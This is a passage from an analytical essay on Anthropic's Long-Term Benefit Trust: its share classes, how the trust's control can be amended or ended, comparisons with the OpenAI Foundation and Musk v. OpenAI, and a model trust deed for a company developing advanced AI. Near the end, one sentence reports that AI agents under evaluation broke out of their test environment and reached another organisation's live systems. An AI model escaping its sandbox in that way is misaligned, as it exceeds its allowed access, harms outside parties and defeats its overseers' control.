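| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
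| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Only the A and N shares carry a right to profits. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but neither can vote on general matters. Selling more shares to the public does not reduce the founders' 50.1%.

The trust acts through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, which must notify them before taking certain major steps.

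The trust has five voting seats for trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. A separate administrative trustee in Delaware has only a narrow role, mostly to keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023, and since then the trustees have elected their successors by majority vote. Terms last one year, with no limit on how many a trustee can serve. Before making an appointment, the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder.

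Two trustees joined in the months before the listing. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and stated that trustees hold no equity in the company. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026).

The founders can normally use their majority only if most of the continuing founders agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders. Employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

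### Could the trust finish its work?

The trust's purpose, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A company can finish developing an AI system, but maintaining it continues for as long as anyone uses it. In that respect, the purpose is more like supporting a widow for life than paying for a student's degree.

It would be easier to show that the purpose had failed. If Anthropic closed or stopped making advanced AI, the trustees could no longer do anything through its board. Failure would be harder to show if Anthropic kept making AI but the trustees thought it could no longer do so responsibly. They might see that as a reason to replace the directors, while a critic might see it as proof that the arrangement had failed.

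Anthropic has published something close to a test of success. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides the company's aims into five "pillars" and assesses progress on each:

- the technical problems of AI safety are solved
- AI safety is a universal practice backed by law
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing
- everyone shares in AI's benefits

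The safety problems could conceivably be solved, or a law on AI safety passed. The other aims have no obvious end point, and a country can lose democracy or prosperity after gaining it. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, and this one ends with a commentary from the trust. The National Fund had no regular review of this kind. But Anthropic itself wrote the assessment, which does not present the five aims as conditions for ending the trust.

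The purpose can also change before anyone achieves it. Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 certificate of incorporation, the founding document that Delaware requires, referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. If the certificate changed again, the effect on the trustees' own purpose would depend on whether the trust agreement refers to the certificate or sets out the purpose in its own words.

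No published account of the trust by its designers, the company or the press describes a term that ends it because its purpose has been achieved. Such a term would be in the trust agreement, so it may exist even though these accounts don't mention it. But every known way to end or change the trust depends on who agrees, and none requires a finding that the trust has achieved its purpose.

### Three ways to change the trust in 2023

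The designers described three ways to amend the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could instead agree on one with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees.

It made sense to let the directors take part only at the beginning. Before the trust could elect most of the board, the directors were largely independent of the trustees. Once the trustees could choose most of the directors, an agreement between the two groups could in effect have been the trustees' decision alone.

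The stockholders' power to act alone was meant as a failsafe. Anthropic said in a 2023 statement that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would then have more experience and the stakes would be higher. The statement did not give the figures.

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety commitments, obtained the certificate from Delaware in 2024. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the figures rise in November 2025, a year after the trust was due to reach full power. From then on, changing the trust's rights under the certificate required one of two votes:

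- holders of 85% of all the votes on general matters
- holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the earliest preferred stock, known as Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock

Before that date, either 75% of the general vote or a simple majority of each of the three groups was enough. Preferred stock is the kind investors in a private company usually buy.

Changing the certificate required the approval of at least 75% of the directors as well as a stockholder vote. On a board of five, that meant four directors. The trust would elect three of the five, so at least two of those three had to agree. Since the trustees could remove the directors they had elected, they could probably have blocked any change. AI Lab Watch thought this gave the trust a lot of independence, but it still worried that the trust agreement, which it had not seen, might contain an easier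 route.

The certificate also provided for the Class T stock to become ordinary stock. AI Lab Watch read it as allowing this only if the trust chose it, so the trust's special rights might otherwise last for ever. It found that reading hard to believe.

### Which of these routes survived the listing?

Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026, before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports finding nothing in the new version that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement.

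The company adopted another charter when it listed. The 2024 formula could not have applied to it unchanged, because that formula counted votes of preferred stock, which is not among the five classes of share the listed company describes. The founders' new share, which gives them 50.1% of the general vote, would also have let them block any proposal that needed 85%. To pass one, they would have needed about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9).

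The power to override the trust now seems to belong mainly to the people who work at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why employees have a special class of shares with voting rights only on limited matters. It would also be a substantial change from 2023, when the designers presented the override as a protection for stockholders in general.

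The registration statement also covers the possible loss of the Class T share. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published the day after the filing, Anthropic said such provisions were a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public-benefit purpose, so the loss of the trust would not by itself turn Anthropic into a company run only for profit.

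| Way to end or change the trust's control | Who has to agree | Position after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment by the trustees and directors | Both groups | Closed under the 2023 terms, because the trust can elect a majority of the board |
| Amendment or conversion by the trustees and stockholders | The trustees and a supermajority of stockholders | In the September 2026 certificate, and probably still open in some form |
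| Amendment without the trustees | Originally a large supermajority of stockholders | Apparently now the founders and employees together |
| Loss or transfer of the Class T share | Depends on how it happens | Anthropic has provided for the consequences |
| Achievement of the purpose | Nobody identified | No known term |

The balance will shift again once most of the founders have left. Their Class F share will then disappear, and the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The override may also become harder to use if it depends on the founders' votes.

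Dividing the board would also slow a takeover if the trust had lost its share by then. A board of seven would be split into groups of two, two and three, so an investor who won every election would still need two annual votes to replace a majority. The trust could therefore end without its opponents immediately gaining control of the company.

### The trust agreement becomes public

For three years, outsiders had to judge the trust without seeing its governing agreement. In early October 2026, loops complained that neither this agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and asked Anthropic to publish both. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and reported that its terms were undisclosed.

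Anthropic filed its registration statement four days after that article appeared. Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the statement. The basic complaint about secrecy is therefore out of date, but it was fair when people made it, because investors and employees had to rely on the company's summary for most of the time the trust was gaining its powers.

Publication should also make the failsafe easier to judge. How hard it is to reach a supermajority depends on who owns the shares that count towards it and how easily the company can issue more. AI Lab Watch raised both points in 2024. Readers can now compare the terms of the agreement with the shareholdings in the prospectus.

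### OpenAI's charity answers to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose directors later controlled a profit-making subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, the same kind of company as Anthropic. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

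The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors. It also has a very valuable investment, while the trust's share has no claim on profits. If the Foundation closed, its wealth would have to go to other charitable uses, so OpenAI's investors could not divide it among themselves.

As a charity, the Foundation answers to the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and to the attorney general of California, where OpenAI is based. Both reviewed the restructuring and agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose it. Under the memorandum with California, the Foundation keeps its power over the company's directors. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order changes to safety procedures, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

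Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set similar conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of its stockholders. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

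These conditions make it hard for the Foundation's directors to give up control quietly. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the final settlement protects the charity better than earlier proposals, which would have left it mainly making grants.

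Aprill also sees weaknesses. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to step in to stop a release.

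The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. AGI broadly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Like Anthropic's purpose, this mission has no clear end point. Building AGI would not complete it, because the benefits would still have to reach everyone.

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and provided for an independent expert panel to verify any announcement that it had. With a lot of money at stake, the parties did not want to leave that judgment to OpenAI alone. No similar panel decides whether the Foundation has achieved its mission.

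### Musk's attempt to enforce the charity's purpose

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and early donor, argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI would breach it by turning the nonprofit's work into a business for private profit. Under the Uniform Trust Code a settlor can enforce a charitable trust, but Musk first had to show that a trust existed. Giving money to a charity in the hope that it will keep to its plans does not necessarily create one.

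In March 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in northern California, refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She thought the charitable-trust claim could go either way, because it was unclear whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October with the claim still undecided. The main legal limits on the restructured business therefore came from negotiations with the attorneys general, who did not have to prove that any particular gift had created a trust.

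### Is Anthropic's trust too weak?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known criticism of the trust, argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders would dislike. If the trustees know that stockholders can remove their powers, they may avoid the decisions for which the trust exists.

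The trust's early record gave critics some support. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and according to loops the trust had still not replaced him in early October. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, so one vacancy removed its majority. The six remaining directors could split evenly, in which case the chief executive had the casting vote.

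Other critics worry more about who the trustees are than about their powers. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He says the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

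The designers answer that the trust is an experiment, and that few people get something like this right the first time. If the trustees proved incompetent or used their power for their own ends, the company would need a way to remove them. Their one-year terms do not provide one, because the other trustees decide who is reappointed.

Jesse Fried, a law professor, has described what can go wrong without such a way out. When the consumer goods company Unilever owned the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, an independent board had protected powers over the brand's social mission. The board's conduct led several American states to divest pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they wanted to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed".

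These arguments justify a failsafe, but not every version. A supermajority of many separate investors would probably use the failsafe only if the trustees had done something plainly harmful. Founders and employees have more in common, including large holdings of the company's stock and a wish to see their work succeed. If they can overrule the trustees, as Mowshowitz concludes, the trust protects Anthropic's mission well against outside investors but much less well against the people who run the company.

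The case for a failsafe also weakens over time by the designers' own reasoning. They expected less need for changes as experience grew, and the thresholds in the 2024 certificate rose accordingly. The trust was more than three years old by the time of the listing, so an override easier to use than the 2024 one would be hard to justify as part of an experiment, unless the experiment had revealed a fault in the trust.

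Formal powers do not always decide the outcome. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and no investor or employee had a legal right to reverse the decision. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

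Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure if they used their directors to stop a profitable model. Employees could threaten to leave whether or not they had a vote. The Class E shares may make a confrontation more orderly, since employees who wanted to overrule the trust could join the founders in doing so formally. But the trustees would know before they acted that the people most affected by their decision might be able to undo it.

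## Which of these devices work on a trust holding advanced AI

Anthropic's trust has no known term that ends it once it has succeeded. Suppose the three founders of another AI company try to write such a term. In 2027 they put a single share into a trust. The share elects four of the company's seven directors, pays no dividend and may not be sold. Five trustees are to hold the share "until advanced AI can be safely governed by ordinary public institutions".

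Suppose that in 2036 Congress creates an agency that licenses the most capable AI models and can order a company to switch one off. The founders want the share back, and three of the five trustees think the trust has done its job. The other two point out that the agency has 40 staff and has never refused a licence.

Published work covers parts of this problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when countries should relax an agreed limit on AI. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, examines who enforces a trust that has no beneficiaries, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, discusses who would police Anthropic's trust. But the rules for ending a trust come from cases about money, land and ordinary company shares. Applying them to the founders' share is an inference, not settled law or a published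 finding, and a court might reason differently.

### Would a court know when the trust had ended?

A trust ends automatically when a terminating event named in its deed happens. This would be the simplest device for the founders if a judge could find as a fact whether that event had happened.

A judge can use ordinary evidence to establish that the agency exists, what the law allows it to do and whether it has ever done it. The word "safely" is harder to apply, because the two groups of trustees could agree on every fact about the agency and still disagree about whether 40 staff are enough. English judges have struck down conditions for this kind of vagueness. The deed also doesn't say which countries' institutions count. An American agency can't license a model that a company trains and runs entirely abroad, but if every country has to be ready, the trust may never end.

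An automatic ending would also cause trouble if nobody noticed it. Suppose a judge decides in 2038 that the trust ended in 2036, and the trustees elected directors twice in between. Those votes would probably stand, because the share was still in the trustees' names and a company can normally rely on its own register. But the trustees would have used a power they should have given up, and anyone who disliked the board's decisions would have a reason to argue for an early ending date.

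Treaties have the same difficulty. Finke considers an agreement that caps the computing power a developer may use to train an AI, and looks for a condition that would justify raising the cap. An accurate condition, such as progress in preparing for advanced AI, tends to be hard to verify, while a fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor guide to the risk. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly provide for a country that wants to leave before the treaty reaches its goal.

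OpenAI and Microsoft once tied part of a contract to the arrival of AGI. Under their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until an expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. According to Willison's history of the clause, the companies dropped it in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) presented the new agreement as more predictable. The companies may have had other commercial reasons, but they apparently preferred terms that did not depend on anyone deciding what counted as AGI.

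The founders would do better with a test of a regulator's powers than one of the AI's safety. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability in AI companies, defines control as a particular person's ability to notice that something is seriously wrong, object, switch the system off and undo what it has done. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. The founders could require the same of a regulator. A judge can find out whether inspectors have access to the company's systems and how long the last shutdown took. Favorable findings wouldn't prove that the AI was safe, but the two sides would at least be arguing about evidence.

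### Humanity cannot consent

*Saunders v Vautier* is no use if the beneficiary is humanity, because everyone would have to agree. There are more than eight billion people, over two billion of them children, and the founders presumably care about people not yet born as well.

Even if a court consented for the children and the unborn, a single adult beneficiary in England could still stop the trust from ending by refusing consent. An American court could overrule such a refusal only if it protected that beneficiary's interest. An annuity can replace lost income, but nothing similar would protect someone who objects that ending the trust will make AI more dangerous.

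English law probably wouldn't accept humanity as a group of beneficiaries. In *McPhail v Doulton*, Lord Wilberforce suggested that a group could be too wide for anyone to run a trust for it, giving the example of "all the residents of Greater London".

If the founders chose a smaller group, they would have the opposite problem. If they named 30 employees as the beneficiaries, for example, the English rule would allow those employees to demand the share as soon as they all agreed, whether or not any public institution could govern AI.

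The trust therefore has to be a purpose trust or a charity, so that nobody can end it by consent. But beneficiaries also watch the trustee. Crawford argues that the real function of requiring a trust to have beneficiaries was to ensure that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. She proposes that purpose trusts should carry stricter duties, more oversight, a time limit and a cap on the resources people can tie up in them. The first three proposals fit the founders' trust well, but a cap would do little because the share has almost no cash value.

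### The material-purpose test as a brake

The *Claflin* rule restrains beneficiaries, so it would not apply directly to a trust without any. The founders could write into the deed a similar restraint on the people most likely to want to end the trust early. Nobody could then end it by agreement unless a court first found that its purpose no longer required it to continue. The deed exists to make people wait, so the judge would not have to look for an unstated purpose as the court did in *Estate of Brown*.

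The founders should copy the Uniform Trust Code's test rather than the Restatement's. Suppose that in 2032 the trust's directors are holding back a model that would earn $20 billion a year. Under the Restatement, a judge could weigh that money, and any diseases the model might help cure, against the founders' caution. Under the Code, the judge would ask only whether the trust was still needed to achieve its purpose. Because the reasons for releasing a powerful model will usually look impressive, a balancing test would give the trust the least protection when the stakes were highest.

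Copying the Code carries a risk because section 411 lets a living settlor and all the beneficiaries agree to end a trust even if it still has a material purpose. If the founders adapted that rule carelessly to a trust with no beneficiaries, they might be able to end it alone.

A restraint like this can prevent a trust from ending too early, but it doesn't help trustees determine when the trust should end. The two cautious trustees could rely on it in 2036, and they would be right to do so if the agency existed mainly on paper. They could make the same argument in 2056, even if the agency had 4,000 staff by then.

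Deviation, the court's power to respond to events the settlor did not foresee, would be a useful supplement. The company might move its best models into a new business where the trustees' share carries no right to elect the board. A judge could then change the trustees' instructions, for example by telling them to use their four directors to block further transfers. The judge could not use this power to give the trustees votes in the new business, because those votes depend on that business's own charter.

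### Cy-près could keep the trustees in control

A court can use cy-près only if the trust is charitable, and a trust holding advanced AI might not be. In *Jackson v. Phillips*, the gift to win legal rights for women failed because changing the law was not a charitable purpose. The same objection might apply to trustees who campaign for an AI law, though it might not if they only wait for better public institutions. Trustees who must also weigh investors' profits, as Anthropic's do, are not serving charity alone.

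If the trust is charitable, cy-près would help most when its purpose becomes impossible. For instance, the company might stop developing AI and license its technology to a rival, leaving the trustees with a board that decides nothing important. A court could then redirect the trust's remaining assets to a similar purpose instead of returning them to the founders.

Cy-près is more dangerous if the trust succeeds. Justice Gray found that the work of Francis Jackson's antislavery trust was unfinished after abolition, because he described its aim as the moral education of the public. A judge using the same reasoning in 2036 could find that the founders' deeper aim was for AI to benefit everyone, and that this work had hardly begun. The same five trustees might then keep control of the company for a purpose the founders never wrote down. Unlike Jackson's money, which ran out once people had spent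 it on schools, a share that elects a board isn't used up.

The founders could try to prevent this by naming someone to receive the share at the end. In a state that has enacted section 413 of the Code, a clause naming a recipient that is not a charity overrides cy-près only during the trust's first 21 years, unless the share is going back to a settlor who is still alive. A trust created in 2027 would otherwise lose that protection in 2048.

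### The share could go back to the founders

If the trust is not charitable and the deed names nobody to receive the share, the share would probably return on a resulting trust to whoever provided it, here the founders. If investors had paid the company to create the share for the trust, they might argue that it should go to them instead.

This result might be tolerable if the trust had succeeded, because a capable agency would be supervising the company and the founders would have no more freedom than the owners of any other AI business. But the same rule applies if the purpose becomes impossible. If the government had plainly lost the ability to regulate AI, the founders would regain control without the outside check they had been waiting for. The prospect of regaining control would also give them a reason to argue that the trust had failed.

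The founders may not get the share themselves, either. By 2036 one may have died and left everything to two children, and another may be bankrupt, with creditors entitled to her property. The deed would then have taken control from three people who understood the company and eventually given it to a group nobody chose.

### Control is harder to hand over than money

Most of these devices were developed for property that a court could divide. Anne, Ben and Clara could split their £1 million however they liked, but voting control is valuable only if it stays undivided. *In re Weiner, decd* (1956) concerned trustees with a controlling interest in a private company. One beneficiary asked for his portion of the shares, and others opposed him. If the founders' trust replaced its share with four, each electing one director, four people could each hold a share, but none of them would control the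 board.

In *Lloyds Bank v Duker*, the judge dealt with a similar problem by ordering the trustees to sell the shares and divide the money. A sale would defeat the purpose here, since the highest bidder might be a rival company or a foreign government. Anthropic's real share avoids this danger because it has no economic rights and the trustees can't sell it (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

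A share without economic rights also leaves the trust with no money for lawyers. The National Fund could pay for years of litigation out of its own investments. Anthropic's trustees can ask the company for resources, but the company may refuse clearly unreasonable expenses, according to the article by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Under the same arrangement, a trustee of the founders' trust who wanted to sue the company might have to ask the company to pay for the lawsuit.

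A mistake about control may also be impossible to correct. Caleb Diplock's next of kin could sue the charities that had received his money by mistake, but a court may not be able to undo what happens after a trust holding advanced AI ends too early. New directors might publish the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. A court could later give the share back to the trustees, but it could not recover every copy of the weights. Ending the trust too late can also do permanent harm if the existing directors hold back a model that would have found a treatment for a fatal disease. Ending it too early seems worse to people who expect advanced AI to be very dangerous, but a judge can't assume that waiting is harmless.

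Someone must also hold the share after the trust ends. In the Gillingham bus case, the trustees could pay unclaimed money into court and leave it there. If a court took the founders' share and did not vote it, the existing directors would normally stay in office until someone elected replacements, which would favour whoever controlled the board at the time. The temporary holder would also need to monitor the company. In *Bartlett and Others v. Barclays Bank Trust Co. Ltd* (1980), the court considered how closely a professional trustee with a majority shareholding should watch a company's management. A trustee who neglects that duty may have to pay compensation, so a cautious bank would have good reason to refuse the job.

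### Should a court decide whether AI is governable?

Judges know little about AI, and expert evidence can only partly make up for this. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell was the only expert Musk called to speak directly about the technology. He testified about dangers such as cyberattacks and AI systems with the wrong goals. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, he gave jurors a serious framework for thinking about competition to build AGI, but his testimony alone could not show that OpenAI had broken a particular founding commitment.

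In the founders' case, too, experts could explain what the company's models can do and whether the agency's inspectors would notice a problem. The judge would still have to decide what the deed requires, but judges routinely interpret deeds.

Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that courts also use administrative law to oversee agencies with more expertise than they have. Caputo is discussing delegating decisions to AI systems, but the point applies at least as well to a panel of human experts. Without repeating the panel's technical work, a judge can check whether it answered the right question and considered the evidence.

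Delay is a more serious problem. Musk sued in 2024, asking the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. He lost in May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Claims for breach of a charitable trust had a three-year limit, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. By the time of the verdict, OpenAI had finished its restructuring.

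The usual answer to delay is an interim order, which keeps things as they are until the trial. But judges don't grant one just because a case is important. AP (2025) reported that when Musk asked for an order blocking OpenAI's conversion, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called it a "stretch" to claim that he would suffer irreparable harm without it. The founders could reduce their dependence on interim orders by forbidding any transfer of the share while a case about the trust is running, so that anyone who wanted to end the trust would have to win the case before the share could be transferred.

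The company could go on releasing models during the lawsuit even if the share were frozen. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards plan for a 90-day launch delay, including the computing bills and promises to customers that would continue during it. A company that had done this could more easily hold back a disputed model until a judge had at least heard the main arguments.

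A court also has power only within its own territory, so a Delaware judge can't inspect a data centre in Singapore. This limit matters less for the share, because a Delaware company's shares exist under Delaware law, and the state's Court of Chancery has a fast procedure for deciding who a company's directors are. It would matter much more if the deed required every country's institutions to be ready, because the judge would have to assess foreign governments on whatever evidence they chose to release.

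Even an American test would give the judge a conflict of interest. Courts are public institutions too, so the judge would be deciding whether the judge's own government was able to do the job. The Attorney General had a similar conflict in the National Fund case. A fair decision is still possible in both situations, but each conflict is a reason to have someone else present the opposing case.

Finally, the court needs people to obey it. Four of Jackson's trustees refused to pay his money to the schools, so the court removed them. Enforcement should be easier with a single share, because a court can order the company to record a new holder. It is much harder if the company's staff revolt against the new board, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Settling who elects the directors also doesn't help if the directors can't control the company's technology. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in September 2026,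 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and reached another organisation's live systems.

These weaknesses are a good reason not to have a court decide first. The deed could name a panel to find the facts and leave the court to review its findings. English judges have generally let such decisions stand if they were honest, reasonable and based on a correct reading of the deed.

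### What the deed would need

In plain words, the founders could replace their single sentence with six terms:

1. The trust ends when a public authority can detect serious problems in the company's most capable AI systems, challenge the company's decisions about them, stop the systems and reverse their release as far as possible. The authority must have demonstrated this within the past two years.
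2. The trustees, the company, the state attorney general, the public authority and a named watchdog may each ask whether the trust has ended, but no more than once a year.
3. A panel of three experts with no financial interest in an AI company answers in writing, with reasons, within four months. A court may review the answer. Nobody may transfer the share in the meantime.
4. The panel must also answer the question every three years, starting in 2030, even if nobody asks.
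5. If the panel misses a deadline, the trustees must ask a court to decide within 30 days. If they do not, they lose office and a named substitute takes the share and goes to court.
6. If the trust succeeds, the company cancels the share, and the ordinary stockholders elect the directors it used to elect. If the purpose becomes impossible, the share goes to a named body with a similar purpose.

The first term describes powers that a panel can test, and it requires a demonstration because an agency may have powers it has never learned to use. The company could undermine this test by helping to stage an easy demonstration, perhaps by letting the agency shut down an old model that no customers need. Finke expects developers to work hard at satisfying any condition that would relax a limit on AI, whatever the purpose behind it, while others may work to keep the limit in place. A simpler test,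 such as three years without a serious AI accident, would also be flawed, because someone who wanted the trust to continue could cause an accident, and a quiet period under the trust's control would not show that AI would be safe without that control.

The list of people who may ask is broad because investors are unlikely to complain about trustees who are too lenient. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that Anthropic's stockholders might sue disloyal trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who permit a strategy that is unsafe and profitable. The filed terms of Anthropic's trust also make enforcement hard for outside investors, who, according to Sharma, must hold 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year before they can enforce the trust and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. In OpenAI's case, Tech Policy Press proposed giving enforcement to the attorneys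 general or to an independent commission of AI experts. The founders' watchdog could be a commission of that kind, funded in advance by the company. Nobody can ask more than once a year, because a rival might try to fund or influence the watchdog to harass the company.

An expert panel should be quicker than a trial and better informed than a judge. The deed limits the panel to questions about the authority's powers because experts can disagree about whether AI is safe in general for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Finke warns that countries might reject an expert council's overall view of AI risk because they worry about different dangers or are more or less cautious than the council. The panel would also need access to the company's internal information. Anthropic's trustees can ask for information, but the company may withhold some of it to protect customers' confidential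 data. The founders' panel should be able to see such material under a duty of secrecy. Many of the people who understand advanced AI best have worked for an AI company or own stock in one, so a panel that excludes them may be independent but easier to mislead.

The review is compulsory because the National Fund's trustees could always put the question off for another year. Finke recommends a first period of five years for a treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. A trust over a single company can probably manage a shorter interval, and three years is already long compared with the pace of AI development. But a known date lets lobbyists time their campaigns, and a company that expects the trust to end could prepare its riskiest project for the following day. The reviews could also become a routine in which the panel always answers "not yet". In states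 that kept the model Code's limit, a purpose trust becomes unenforceable after 21 years, so the founders would need to plan for the limit taking effect in 2048 or choose a state without it.

The fifth term avoids rewarding people for doing nothing. If the trust ended whenever the panel was late, anyone who wanted it to end could obstruct the panel. If it continued, the trustees could keep their power by ignoring a deadline. Under Finke's proposal, countries that cannot agree after five years may extend the treaty by two years or end it, but they must still agree on which. Replacing the trustees makes the people who failed to act bear the consequences. This would fail if the substitute was just as passive, or if the company withheld information to make the panel late and then persuaded the trustees not to go to court.

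The last term keeps the share away from the founders and distinguishes success from failure. If public institutions can govern AI, the company no longer needs a special guardian, and its stockholders can elect the board as they would elsewhere. This would be more attractive if many people around the world owned stock, as they would under the model that *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes. The company's charter must contain the same term, because a trust deed can't cancel a share or change how stockholders vote. The term could fail badly if the founders still held most of the ordinary votes. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of that company's ordinary votes, and in a company like that, cancelling the trust's share would give the founders the whole board. The charter would therefore need to limit the founders' votes for those four seats.

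The trustees and the company could still defeat all six terms by agreeing to change them. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a proposal for giving AI systems a limited form of legal personality, lets a company alter its purpose only through publicly documented procedures and requires annual outside audits. The founders could add a similar rule and give the watchdog time to challenge any amendment before it took effect. But such a rule can also make a mistake in the deed hard to correct. For example, if the named public authority closed and nobody could agree on a replacement, the trustees would need a court to update the deed.
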